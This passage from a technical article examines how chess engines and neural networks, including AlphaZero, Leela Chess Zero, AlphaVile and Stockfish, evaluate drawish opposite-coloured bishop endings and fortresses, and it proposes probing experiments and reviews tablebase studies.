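To bring the evaluation closer to zero, *c* should be negative when White is ahead and positive when Black is ahead, where *m* is negative. A fixed *c* therefore makes one of the two cases worse. Putting the sum through an S-shaped function such as tanh doesn't help, because the function keeps the scores in the same order.

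Multiplication treats both sides alike:

*v* = *m*(1 − *ko*), with *k* between 0 and 1.

Since *o* already combines facts about two bishops, the network has to combine three facts: the material, the colour of one bishop's square and the colour of the other's. Handwritten engines can simply multiply the score by a factor. For example, when only one pawn was left in an opposite-coloured bishop ending, an older Stockfish multiplied its score by 0 or, very rarely, 9/64, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0019* (2018).

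No single *k* suits every ending. If the side that is ahead never loses, Emms's estimates imply an average result of about 0.01 with one extra pawn, 0.5 with two and 0.9 with three, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0. With same-coloured bishops, two extra pawns give an average above 0.9. Opposite-coloured bishops therefore remove almost all of a one-pawn advantage, nearly half of a two-pawn advantage and at most a tenth of a three-pawn advantage. The distance between the pawns and the presence of rooks or queens also affect *k*.

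### What the training target rewards

A network learns such distinctions only if they reduce its training error. AlphaZero's value head predicts *v* = P(win) − P(loss). The probabilities in this table are invented to show which distinctions help predict *v*.

| Invented position | Win | Draw | Loss | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite-coloured bishops, equal pawns | 4% | 92% | 4% | 0 |
| Queens on the board, both kings exposed, equal material | 44% | 12% | 44% | 0 |
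| Opposite-coloured bishops, one pawn ahead | 12% | 87% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Same-coloured bishops, one pawn ahead | 48% | 49% | 3% | 0.45 |
| Queens on the board, both kings exposed, slightly better | 50% | 11% | 39% | 0.11 |

Suppose a network initially outputs *v* = 0 for both level positions. Its average squared error is 0.08 for the bishop ending and 0.88 for the middlegame with exposed kings, but no other value would reduce either error, because wins pull the output up exactly as much as losses pull it down. Training therefore gives the value head no lasting push to distinguish the two positions.

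A win-draw-loss head does. It usually trains on the loss

−Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the predicted probability of each outcome and *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for the actual result and 0 for the others. The average push on the draw output is the actual share of draws minus the predicted one. If the network starts by giving each outcome a third, the push is 0.92 − 0.33 = +0.59 for the bishop ending and 0.12 − 0.33 = −0.21 for the middlegame, so the two predictions move apart.

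In the positions with an extra pawn, however, even a network that predicts only *v* makes a smaller error if it separates 0.11 from 0.45. But a researcher who saw only the output 0.11 couldn't tell whether the position was a drawish ending or a sharp middlegame.

Leela Chess Zero originally produced a single value, like AlphaZero, but switched to win-draw-loss heads in 2019. The project's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives two drawn games from a championship final against Stockfish as examples. In game 53, Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22, while Leela gave both sides good winning chances and kept the probability of a draw below 50% until move 50. In game 71, Leela predicted a dead draw from early on. A single expected score could have been close to zero in both games.

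The same post criticises measuring advantages in pawns. A one-pawn deficit is usually defensible, a second pawn usually decides the game, and an eleventh changes nothing. Opposite-coloured bishop endings are a further problem for this scale, because a second pawn often doesn't decide them.

Leela learns from games against itself, so its draw probabilities should reflect how often its own games are drawn, which may differ from the rate among people. Its developers have tried to correct for such differences. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) presents a way of rescaling the win, draw and loss probabilities to make them more realistic.

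No one seems to have published a test of these probabilities on opposite-coloured bishop endings. *On the Road to Perfection?* compares Leela's moves with tablebases in endings of three to five pieces. Its five-piece sample was queen and rook against queen, so it did not cover opposite-coloured bishop endings with an extra pawn, which have at least five pieces.

### Training without draws

DeepChess had less information about draws than any of these networks, because its training data left out all of the roughly 254,000 drawn games.

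Without draws, the network can learn only how often each side wins the games that somebody wins:

P(win) / (P(win) + P(loss)).

In the invented table, once draws are removed, the side that is a pawn ahead wins 12 of 13 games (92%) with opposite-coloured bishops and 48 of 51 (94%) with same-coloured bishops. The large difference in *v*, 0.11 against 0.45, almost disappears because opposite-coloured bishops mostly turn wins into draws, which the filter removes.

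DeepChess could still learn to recognise opposite-coloured bishops if they affect who wins, for example by helping an attack. But its training provided little evidence that they lead to draws. It might even evaluate an extra pawn in an opposite-coloured bishop ending as nearly decisive.

David and colleagues found no benefit from adding drawn games, but DeepChess could still have a serious weakness in drawish endings. Few games may depend on such endings, and search can avoid some of the resulting mistakes. The researchers also tested DeepChess on nearly identical positions, but they don't name opposite-coloured bishops among the features tested.

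### AlphaVile's extra inputs

In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues gave a network the comparison of bishop colours directly, so it did not have to learn to work it out. They were developing AlphaVile, a network that combines the local calculations of AlphaZero's design with a few transformer layers. They also tested a new set of inputs and a new value head on AlphaVile and on their own version of AlphaZero's network.

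The original input had 39 planes. Czech and colleagues removed the planes for the player's colour and the move number and added 15 others:

- one plane that is 1 everywhere if the only bishops are two on opposite colours, and 0 everywhere otherwise
- one plane with a checkerboard pattern, which marks the colour of every square
- one plane for each side showing the squares that its pieces occupy
- one plane showing the pieces that give check
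- five planes for the difference in each type of material, and five for the player's own material.

A network could calculate all of these from the pieces' positions, but Czech and colleagues argue that providing them frees it to compute other things. The new inputs show whether a position has opposite-coloured bishops, but not that such endings are often drawn.

The new value head predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and the number of moves left. The program subtracts the probability of a loss from that of a win to get the usual value *v* for its search.

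In AlphaVile, the new inputs added 96.7 ± 30.4 Elo points and the new head 33.2 ± 19.0. Together they improved the AlphaZero network by as much as 180 Elo points. The inputs seem to have helped mainly with evaluation. The network's accuracy in predicting moves hardly changed (58.63% before and 58.67% after), while its value error fell from 0.4448 to 0.4371, far more than the variation between training runs.

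Czech and colleagues added all 15 planes together, so the gain can't be attributed to the plane for opposite-coloured bishops. They estimated how much each plane influences the output using integrated gradients, which gradually changes the input from a neutral starting point to the actual position and adds up each plane's effect along the way. Among the new planes, the ones showing each side's occupied squares had the most influence.

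### Twenty endings from the AlphaVile study

For a case study, Czech and colleagues collected 20 textbook positions with opposite-coloured bishops and compared two AlphaZero-type networks. The standard network had the old inputs and value head, and the extended network had the new ones. The table lists all 20 positions and omits the signs of the values, because both networks always favoured the side with more pawns. The ideal value is 0 for a draw and 1 for a win.

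| Position | Extra pawns | Perfect play | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns on c6 and e5 | 2 | Draw | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Miller–Saidy, 1971 | 2 | Draw | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Alekhine–Lasker, 1924 | 2 | Draw | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Blockade of pawns on d5 and e5 | 2 | Draw | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Fortress with four pawns against one | 3 | Draw | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Berger–Kotlerman, 1948 | 2 | Draw | 0.64 | 0.42 |
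| Piskov–Nunn | 2 | Draw | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Sokolov–McShane | 2 | Draw | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Sokolov–McShane, final position | 3 | Draw | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Lautier–Rublevsky, 2003 | 2 | Draw | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Fischer–Donner, 1966, with queens and rooks | 1 | Draw | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Fischer–Donner, after the trades | 1 | Draw | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Fischer–Polugaevsky, 1970 | 1 | Draw | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Vidmar–Maróczy, 1932 | 3 | Draw | 0.49 | 0.56 |
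| Pawns on c4 and h5 | 2 | Draw | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Ending with a rook on each side | 1 | Win | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Pawns on c6 and f5 | 2 | Win | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Pawns on d6 and e6 | 2 | Win | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Nunn's position | 1 | Win | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Kotov–Botvinnik, 1955 | 1 | Win | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Czech and colleagues discuss two of these in detail. In the position that Miller resigned, the standard network gave −0.4940 from White's point of view and the extended one gave −0.2304, closer to the correct result, a draw. In the Kotov–Botvinnik game, Black is a pawn up and wins by giving up two pawns to create a new passed pawn. The two networks barely differed here, with the standard one giving Black 0.4053 and the extended one 0.4225.

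They conclude that the new inputs and value head significantly improve the evaluation of these endings. The full list gives only weak support for this. The average value for the 15 drawn positions fell from 0.447 to 0.399, but the extended network's value was closer to zero in only 8 of them. The fall of 0.048 has a standard error of about 0.035, so it could easily be due to chance. The average for the five won positions stayed at 0.519.

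The two networks were also almost equally bad at telling draws from wins. Of the 75 possible pairs of a drawn and a won position, the standard network gave the won position the higher value in 42 and the extended network in 43. Guessing would give about 37 or 38.

The networks handled some closely related positions better. With White's pawns on c6 and e5, the position is a draw, but if the e5 pawn is on f5 instead, White wins because the pawns are further apart. This change raised the standard network's value by 0.07 and the extended network's by 0.13. Both networks also gave White a much higher value with pawns on d6 and e6 than in the blockade with pawns on d5 and e5, though the kings and Black's bishop are also on different squares in these two positions.

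The standard network gave the blockade a value of 0.43 and the extended one gave it 0.46, even though a defender can hold the position by moving a bishop back and forth. Czech and colleagues trained the networks on more than a million games between people rated above 2200, so the networks were learning how often such players win rather than the result of perfect play. Emms's estimate for two extra pawns implies an average of about 0.5. The networks may have learned roughly how this type of ending turns out without learning why this particular position is safe.

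Because the networks were trained on human games, the study also can't show whether self-play leads a network to the concept. "AlphaZero" here refers only to the network's design. The value head had little weight in training, to avoid overfitting. This low weight may have limited what either network learned about endings.

All 20 positions in the case study have opposite-coloured bishops, so the new plane is 1 everywhere in all of them and can't by itself help the network distinguish the draws from the wins. It could move the network's evaluations of all such endings closer to a draw, but checking this would require similar positions with same-coloured bishops, and the study includes none. The study reports only *v*, although the new head gives the probability of a draw directly.

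### A winning ending played by MAV

A program that has learned about these endings should also choose well when to enter one. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) gives an annotated example from MAV, a language model that DeepMind trained on written descriptions of positions in chess and other board games. For chess, its training included Stockfish's evaluations of the moves. In the example, MAV, using a search of 2,000 simulations per move, played White against Stockfish at level 19.

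On move 26, MAV let a black bishop capture one of its rooks, and two moves later it traded its other rook for a rook and a pawn. This left White with a light-squared bishop and six pawns against Black's dark-squared bishop and four pawns.

According to the annotations, only one move now won. MAV pushed its d-pawn to d5, which let the black bishop take a pawn on b2. After further captures, White had pawns on a2, g3 and h2 against a single black pawn on h7. White was still two pawns ahead, but now had a passed a-pawn with five files between it and White's next nearest pawn.

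Black eventually gave up the bishop for the g-pawn and moved the king to the a8 corner. This is the standard way to draw against a rook pawn when the bishop can't control the promotion square, but White's light-squared bishop controlled a8 and could help drive the king out. The a-pawn promoted on move 80 and White gave checkmate on move 86.

Schultz and colleagues write that MAV correctly evaluated the ending as won when it gave up the rook on move 26. The game fits this description, but it doesn't show that MAV had learned that such endings are usually drawish. A program that only counted pawns would also have favoured an ending in which it was two ahead. The push to d5 is better evidence that MAV had learned about widely separated pawns, although it may have found the move by searching ahead. This is also a single game from a selection of MAV's best play, and MAV could have learned about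 these endings from Stockfish's evaluations.

A more revealing game would be one in which the program turned down an extra pawn because taking it led to a drawn ending.

For each move, MAV spreads its prediction over 64 ranges of winning chances instead of giving a single expected score. In one example, a safe rook move gets a narrow peak at 40–45%, while a risky bishop sacrifice gets substantial probability for low, equal and high chances. The spread reflects MAV's uncertainty about Stockfish's score, so it isn't a draw probability. It might still differ between a dead draw and a sharp position with the same average, but if Stockfish scores both at 0.0, a perfect imitation of Stockfish would give both the same narrow peak.

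### Changing only the defender's bishop

No one has tested whether AlphaZero learned that opposite-coloured bishop endings tend to be drawn. McGrath and colleagues list concepts with "ocb" in the name, a common abbreviation for opposite-coloured bishops, but these count pawns on squares of the other colour from a side's only bishop.

A matched pair of positions would test this more directly. In the blockade, White has a king on d4, a bishop on b5 and pawns on d5 and e5, and Black has a king on e7 and a bishop on c7. Moving only the black bishop from c7 to b7 puts both bishops on light squares. A network that associates opposite-coloured bishops with draws should then give White a higher value and, if it has a win-draw-loss head, a lower probability of a draw.

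Moving the bishop from c7 to b8 instead would change the squares it attacks but keep it on the same colour, so this move would serve as a control for the change in attacked squares. Researchers would also need many pairs of positions, excluding any in which a king is in check or a side can immediately win a piece or pawn.

A stricter version uses four positions, with each bishop on a light square in two of them and on a dark square in the other two. Let *v*<sub>LD</sub> be White's value with the white bishop on a light square and the black bishop on a dark one, and similarly for the others. The effect of the bishops having the same colour is

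*I* = ½(*v*<sub>LL</sub> + *v*<sub>DD</sub> − *v*<sub>LD</sub> − *v*<sub>DL</sub>).

If an evaluation only adds up scores for pieces on squares, *I* is exactly zero because each bishop's score is added once and subtracted once. Suppose, with invented values, that a network gives 0.80 and 0.76 to the same-coloured positions and 0.30 and 0.34 to the opposite-coloured ones. The two averages then differ by *I* = 0.46, which no sum of separate bishop scores could produce. If the network's last step is tanh, researchers should undo it before calculating *I*, since the curve alone could make *I* nonzero.

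Varying the material would show whether the network shrinks the advantage or only adds a bonus. If it shrinks the advantage, switching from opposite-coloured to same-coloured bishops should raise White's value when White is ahead and lower it when Black is ahead. With equal pawns, White's value should stay about the same on average, but the draw probability should still fall. Adding rooks or queens would test the exceptions, since opposite-coloured bishops may then raise an attacking side's value instead of lowering it.

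Another check is to mirror the position by exchanging the a-file with the h-file, the b-file with the g-file and so on, which turns every light square into a dark one. Without castling, the mirrored position is equivalent to the original, so a network that has learned the ending correctly should give both the same evaluation. If the evaluations differ, the network has learned something about particular squares that doesn't matter in this ending.

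The tests should use the network without search, so that a good result can't come from calculating moves. Leela normally reads earlier boards as well as the current one, which is a problem because a bishop can't change the colour of its squares during a game. Cruz used a version of Leela's policy network, made by Jenner and colleagues, that reads only the current board and plays about equally well. A test of draw probabilities would need a value head adapted in the same way.

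Researchers have used similar designs for other questions. David and colleagues compared nearly identical positions in DeepChess, and *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes positions with different numbers of extra light-squared bishops to see whether these bishops affect an engine's judgement. Neither study switches one bishop to squares of the other colour while keeping the number of pieces the same.

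The extended network from the AlphaVile study allows an even simpler experiment, because it receives information about opposite-coloured bishops in a separate input plane. Researchers could change that plane from 1 to 0 and leave every piece where it is. If the network then consistently gave the side with more pawns a larger advantage, it would be using the plane to evaluate these endings as more drawish. If its evaluations stayed the same, it might be ignoring the plane or working out the bishops' colours from the board.

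## Solved endings and fortresses as tests

Tablebases let researchers check a program's judgement of an ending without relying on another engine. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reports that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece set.

A tablebase can check either a program's moves or its evaluation. Most of the chess studies have tested moves.

### Leela's moves in small endings

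In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller tested two versions of Leela Chess Zero in nine endings, using only positions in which some legal move would change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it threw away a win or turned a draw into a loss. A move that won slowly still counted as correct. The stronger version made no mistakes with a queen or a rook against a bare king. The table gives its results in the other seven endings, with the kings omitted from the names of the endings.

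| Ending | Positions | Mistakes by the policy head alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 5 (0.06%) | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 (0.01%) | 0 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 (0.14%) | 13 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 (0.15%) | 36 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 (0.24%) | 196 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 (0.25%) | 46 |
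| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 (0.44%) | 423 |

Across the six four-piece endings, the fully trained network's policy head made mistakes in 0.23% of positions without search. The weaker version, saved early in training, made mistakes in 10% without search and 0.8% with it. The fully trained network without search therefore did better than the early one with search, so most of the improvement came from what the network had learned.

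Search occasionally led to a worse move than the policy head alone. In one pawn ending, the policy head gave the winning pawn move a slightly higher probability (35.6%) than a king move that only draws (34.8%), but the value head rated the king move higher. With up to 1,600 simulations, the value head's error led the search to select the drawing move. It needed about 2,700 to settle on the win. Haque's thesis, also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, concludes that search hurts when the value head is badly wrong throughout the positions being searched. Fortresses are likely to cause this kind of error.

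Whether draws were harder than wins depended on the ending. With a queen against a rook, where few positions are drawn, the policy head made mistakes in 2% of the draws and 0.15% of the wins. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) also found draws much harder in a sample of positions with a queen and rook against a queen. In many of the smaller endings, draws were easier than wins.

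In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) compared Leela with Stockfish 15.1 in 17 endings. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.67% of the drawn positions and Leela in 1.07%. When White had a bishop and knight against a pawn, Stockfish's rate rose to 7.5% and Leela's to 3.6%.

None of these studies includes an ending with a bishop on each side. Even if one did, counting mistakes would reveal little about whether a program had learned drawishness. In a dead draw almost any sensible move keeps the result, so a program could make very few mistakes while evaluating the position as a win. Researchers would need to compare its evaluation with the tablebase result.

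### Predicting the result itself

Haworth (2019), in *Chess endgame news*, includes a 1998 study by Haworth and Velliste that tested whether neural networks could classify positions with a king and pawn against a king as wins or draws. Each network received 32 numbers. Six gave the files and ranks of the pieces. The other 26, which the researchers calculated from these six, included the black king's distance from the promotion square and whether the pawn could reach that square unaided.

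With White to move, networks trained on 125 positions classified 74–82% of another 125 correctly. This is hardly evidence of learning, because always answering "win" would be right for 76.5% of all such positions. With Black to move, networks trained on 136 positions classified 82–90% of another 136 correctly, while always answering "win" would be right for 58.4% of all such positions. These comparisons are rough because the researchers deliberately included some borderline positions.

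A later network misclassified only 51 of 20,643 positions with the pawn on the a-file, but it had trained on those same positions. The pawn stood on a2 in 23 of these errors. Haworth and Velliste use ten of the 23 to show that a pawn is sometimes better placed on a2 than on a3 because it can advance two squares at once, a rule the network had not been given.

Wang, Müller and Schaeffer, in *Deep Dive on Checkers Endgame Data*, gave a network much less help and far more data. It received only the positions of the checkers pieces and predicted a win, draw or loss. After training on 202 million positions with up to seven pieces, it correctly classified 95.5% of 58 million others. With a thousandth of the training data, it correctly classified 90.8%. Most of its errors were in drawn positions.

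Larger endings were harder. A network trained only on five-piece positions was right about 82.9% of seven-piece ones. Wang and colleagues then took a network trained on two to five pieces, kept its main layers fixed and retrained the last layers on seven-piece positions. It was right about 94.9% of them, compared with 95.8% for a network trained entirely on seven-piece positions.

The control makes that result weaker evidence that the network had learned general patterns. With random numbers in the main layers, retraining the last layers still gave 90.3%, so the patterns learned from smaller endings removed about half of the remaining errors. If the same holds for chess, a network could learn something about opposite-coloured bishops from tablebase positions and apply it to larger endings, but it would probably need some examples of those too.

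### Rules that people can read

These networks give an answer without a reason. An older line of research tried to turn solved endings into rules that a person could read. Ross Quinlan's program ID3 produced a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a classification. At each step it chose the question that most reduced the uncertainty about the answer, measured by the entropy

*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

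where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of positions in each class.

For example, Haworth lists 83,622 positions with Black to move in king and pawn against king. White wins 48,795 of them, which gives an entropy of 0.98. Suppose the first question is whether the pawn can simply run to promotion.

1. The answer is yes in 36,958 positions. White wins all of these, so their entropy is zero.
2. The answer is no in the other 46,664. White wins 25% of these, which gives an entropy of 0.82.
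3. The weighted average is 0.46, so this one question removes more than half of the uncertainty.

A tree that stopped there would have a single rule, that White wins if the pawn can run and the game is otherwise a draw. It would be right 86% of the time, about as often as the 1998 networks were on new positions. But whoever supplies the question of whether the pawn can run must already know a good deal of chess, including how pawns promote and how far a king can travel in the meantime.

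Alen Shapiro's structured induction needed more human help. An expert divided the ending into smaller problems, and the program learned a short tree for each. A higher-level tree then used the answers from these trees as its inputs. This kept the trees readable, but the expert had supplied both the breakdown of the problem and the features used to describe positions. Haworth and Velliste write that automatic rule induction produced only a few results on chess endings. They suggest that researchers may have chosen the wrong features or combined them badly, or that suitable features may not exist.

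Opposite-coloured bishops would be a hard case for ID3 unless someone supplied a feature comparing the colours of the bishops' squares. Every position has a mirror image with the same result and the square colours swapped, so the colour of one bishop's square doesn't help predict the result by itself. ID3 chooses each test by how well that test alone separates the results, so it would have no basis for choosing either bishop's square colour, although the two colours together matter a great deal.

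Inductive logic programming needs less chess vocabulary. It searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples, using a few relations that the researchers provide. In a standard exercise, the program learns which positions with a white king and rook against a black king are illegal when it is White's turn, for example because Black is already in check. It receives the file and rank of each piece and relations such as "adjacent" and "less than". One rule that such programs learn is

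illegal if rook's file = black king's file.

This rule nearly describes how a rook gives check along a file, though nobody told the program how a rook moves. It is wrong when the white king stands between the rook and the black king and blocks the check, so the program needs another rule for that exception.

Predicting how many moves White needs to win this ending is much harder. *Classification of the Chess Endgame problem using Logistic Regression, Decision Trees* (Fayed, 2021) cites an accuracy of only 16% for inductive logic programming on 28,056 positions, with draws as a separate class. Using only the pieces' files and ranks, Fayed reached 79% with a decision forest, which lets many trees vote, and 85% with a neural network. The logic program's rules were readable, but neither of Fayed's more accurate models produces a rule that a player could learn.

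### A position that three bishops cannot break

Many fortresses have too many pieces for a tablebase, so researchers rely on human analysis for the correct result. Roger Penrose proposed a well-known example. White, to move, has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has the following pieces:

- a king on a6, a queen on a5, and rooks on a4 and b5
- bishops on e5, f4 and g3, all dark squares
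- pawns on a3, b4, c5, b6 and a7.

Black's enormous advantage is useless because only the three bishops can move. Other black pieces surround the queen and rooks. The king's only empty neighbouring square is b7, which the white pawn on c6 guards. White's pawns or Black's own pieces block every black pawn.

All four white pawns and the white king stand on light squares, where the dark-squared bishops can't attack them. The king can stay on light squares for the rest of the game by moving diagonally. After fifty moves by each side, the game is a draw.

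White can still lose by doing anything else. Taking a rook opens the cage. If the pawn moves to c7, it no longer guards b7 and a bishop can capture it. Black also has to keep the bishops guarding c7, or the pawn can advance and promote.

*Diversifying AI* reports that the policy head of a version of AlphaZero gave all the legal moves in this position about the same probability. The value head predicted a win, but after a search the program predicted a loss. Its evaluation was unstable, although the whole argument about the position depends on the colour of a few squares.

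The DeepMind researchers also varied the number of bishops. A web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, correctly evaluated the position as a draw when Black had one bishop but not when Black had two. The second bishop moves on the same colour as the first and doesn't help Black break through, so Stockfish's evaluation apparently depended on the amount of material.

In another group of positions, White has one, four or nine light-squared bishops and three pawns. Black has only a king and three pawns on dark squares. The black pawns block the white ones and defend each other, and the king defends the last one. These positions closely resemble the test suggested earlier, in which White gets a second bishop that can't attack the blockade. The study doesn't report how the engines evaluated each position.

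### Solve rates for engines and a varied team

The grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several Leela networks on fortresses in 2021, adding or removing pieces to create variations. According to *Diversifying AI*, even the best network failed to solve all of them with a million simulations. Sometimes the search hardly examined the correct move, and in other cases Leela played it but misjudged the position. More exploration helped, and Steingrimsson suggested training a more varied group of players.

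*Diversifying AI* tested a team of ten AlphaZero players that shared one network, with an extra input to identify the player. Nine received a bonus for placing their pieces differently from the others, while player 0 trained only on game results. On each puzzle, every player ran its own search, and a rule based on their evaluations chose one answer.

The researchers used two small collections designed to be hard for engines. The Penrose set has 53 positions, mostly fortresses and other blocked positions. A program solves one if its evaluation after a search is within 0.25 of the correct result, on a scale where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. The Challenge set has 15 puzzles that require the right moves, and several involve building a fortress.

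In one Challenge puzzle, White gives up a bishop on a4 and then pushes pawns to b3, c4, d5 and e6 with check, followed by f5. White's eight pawns then all stand on light squares, each facing a black pawn. Black's dark-squared bishop can't attack them, and the two black rooks have no way through. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* gives these moves for what appears to be the same position.

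In the table's short test, the ordinary engines had two minutes a move and the AlphaZero players had a million simulations. In the long test, these limits rose to 20 minutes and 100 million simulations. The AlphaZero players in the long test had also trained for longer, and the team had ten players instead of five.

| Program | Penrose set, short | Penrose set, long | Challenge set, short | Challenge set, long |
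|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% | 34.7% | 46.7% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Crystal | 54.5% | 58.5% | 51.8% | 53.3% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% | 28.9% | 30.0% |
| Team, player 0 | 40.9% | 50.3% | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Team, chosen answer | 41.5% | 49.7% | 17.8% | 42.2% |
| Team, any player correct | 43.4% | 54.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

The best team result counts a puzzle as solved if at least one player is right, which requires knowing the solution. When the team had to choose one answer, it beat ordinary AlphaZero on the Penrose set by 4.4 percentage points in the long test, or about two positions, and did no better than player 0. With such a small gap and only one training run per system, this is weak evidence that variety helps with fortresses. On 200 hard puzzles from a computer chess forum, the team's advantage was larger, at 77.6% against 66.0%.

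A program that called every position in the Penrose set a draw would have scored 87%, more than any of the engines, because 46 of the 53 positions are draws by the listed solutions. The low scores show that engines too often predict a decisive result when one side has much more material. But a high score would not prove that a program could recognise fortresses. A fairer set would pair each fortress with a similar position in which the stronger side can break through, as some of the Penrose variations do.

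With ten times as long to think, Stockfish 8 gained less than two points on the Penrose set but 17 on the forum puzzles. Stockfish 15 gained 14 points on the Penrose set, so longer search can help a newer engine with some blocked positions.

Crystal, a version of Stockfish with handwritten code for detecting fortresses, had the highest score but solved fewer than 60%. A commenter on *Generalisation isn't actually that important* says fortress detection has not been worth the extra complexity in Stockfish. Nobody seems to have published results on these sets for newer engines, and Stockfish has had several major versions since.

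### Practising on the fortresses

The researchers trained another version of AlphaZero that began half of its self-play games from positions in the two sets. It received no solutions and had to learn from how those games ended, but it then evaluated 96% of the Penrose set correctly. The original AlphaZero's poor scores therefore don't mean that its network can't represent the right answers.

The score reached 100% after further changes to training. One was to start some games with the fifty-move counter already at 20, 40, 60 or 80 half-moves. These games reached a draw sooner, which made it easier for the network to connect the blocked position with the result.

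The size of the improvement is uncertain because the study gives ordinary AlphaZero 3.64% in this comparison, far below the 40.9% in the table, and doesn't explain the difference. A score of 3.64% would be 2 out of 55, but the set has 53 positions, so the researchers may have used an earlier version of the set.

Tests on positions left out of training are more informative. When the researchers left out 17 positions at random, the program evaluated 15 correctly, but most of these had close relatives among the 36 positions it had trained on. When they instead left out Penrose's three-bishop position and all 16 of its variations, the program got only 2 of the 17 right. Calling all 17 draws would have scored 15. The program had learned about particular blocked structures, but not a general rule that pieces are worth little when they can't reach the squares that matter.

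## Comparison with handwritten engine rules and with human players

Before chess engines used neural networks, programmers wrote endgame knowledge into them by hand. Stockfish's old evaluation handled opposite-coloured bishops in a few lines of public code, so we can read the exact rules and compare them with the network that replaced them and with what players learn from books.

### The scale factor

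Stockfish's handwritten evaluation gave each position a middlegame score *m* and an endgame score *e*, then blended the two. In the code of Stockfish 12, which the software project Debian keeps in its archive, the blend is

*v* = *pm* + (1 − *p*)*e* × *f*/64,

where *p* falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. The scale factor *f* is at most 64 in most positions, and 64 leaves the endgame score unchanged. With opposite-coloured bishops, the code normally sets it as follows:

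- If only the bishops, kings and pawns remain, *f* = 18 + 4 × (passed pawns of the side that is ahead).
- If there are other pieces too, *f* = 22 + 3 × (all the pieces of the side that is ahead, including its king and pawns).

Suppose White has a bishop and four pawns, two of them passed, against a bishop and two pawns. The position counts entirely as an ending, and the endgame score is +2.00 pawns.

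1. With opposite-coloured bishops, *f* = 18 + 4 × 2 = 26.
2. The final score is 2.00 × 26/64 = 0.81.
3. With same-coloured bishops, a different line of the code applies. It gives 36 + 7 for each white pawn, up to a maximum of 64. Four pawns reach the maximum, so the score stays at 2.00.

A learned evaluation also needs this multiplication. In the earlier formula *v* = *m*(1 − *ko*), *k* would be about 0.59 here. The four-position comparison of bishop colours would give *I* = 2.00 − 0.81 = 1.19 pawns.

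If each side also had a rook, White would have seven pieces, counting the king and pawns. The factor would then be 43, so the endgame part of the score would keep about two thirds of its value. The reduction shrinks as pieces are added and disappears when the side that is ahead has 14, which brings the factor to 64. Players regard opposite-coloured bishops as an advantage in an attack, but the code has essentially no bonus for an attacker who has them.

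The factor also ignores the distance between the passed pawns. Two pawns side by side get the same 26 as two on opposite edges of the board, although the widely separated pair is much more likely to win. Another part of the code partly compensates by slightly raising the endgame score when there are pawns on both wings. A later version of Stockfish's *evaluate.cpp*, with a 2022 copyright date, also subtracts 4 from the factor when all the pawns are on one wing. In the example, that would lower the score from 0.81 to 0.69.

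Stockfish 12 also had a more general safeguard. It multiplied every evaluation by (100 − *r*)/100, where *r* is the number of moves by both sides since the last capture or pawn move. After 25 such moves by each player, a score of 0.81 would shrink to 0.41. This works for any blockade, but only once the players have started shuffling pieces back and forth. The code applied the same reduction to the network's evaluations, so Stockfish 12 kept some handwritten knowledge of drawishness even when the network evaluated the position.

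### Rules for particular endings

Some endings had their own rules, which overrode the general factor. For a bishop and one pawn against a bishop of the opposite colour, Stockfish's *endgame.cpp* set the factor to zero wherever the pieces stood, with a comment that the ending is "almost always a draw". In 2018 the developers removed exceptions that had set the factor to 9/64 in about one position in 7,200, according to Next Chess Move.

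With two pawns against none, the code recognises only some basic draws. If both pawns are on the same file, for example, it recognises a draw only when the defending king is ahead of them on that file, on a square the enemy bishop can't attack. When none of these special rules applies, the code uses the general factor.

The wrong rook pawn also takes only a few lines. The code sets the factor to zero if

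- all the stronger side's pawns are on the a-file, or all are on the h-file
- the promotion square and the stronger side's bishop are on different colours
- the defending king is on the promotion square or next to it.

The last condition is stricter than the rule players learn, which requires only that the king can reach the corner in time. Stockfish's search has to find the king's route there.

People supplied the concept and the form of these Stockfish rules, but game results helped decide which versions survived. Vizvezdenec (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180910-1022*, made the factor depend on how asymmetrical the pawns were. In one test of 31,490 fast games, the new version won 6,870 and lost 6,587, a score of 50.4%. SFisGOD (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20191123-2323*, simplified the factor again, arguing that improvements elsewhere can make an old refinement unnecessary. KnightCap's programmers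 likewise supplied the opposite-coloured bishops feature and left its weight to be learned from games.

### From handwritten rules to a network

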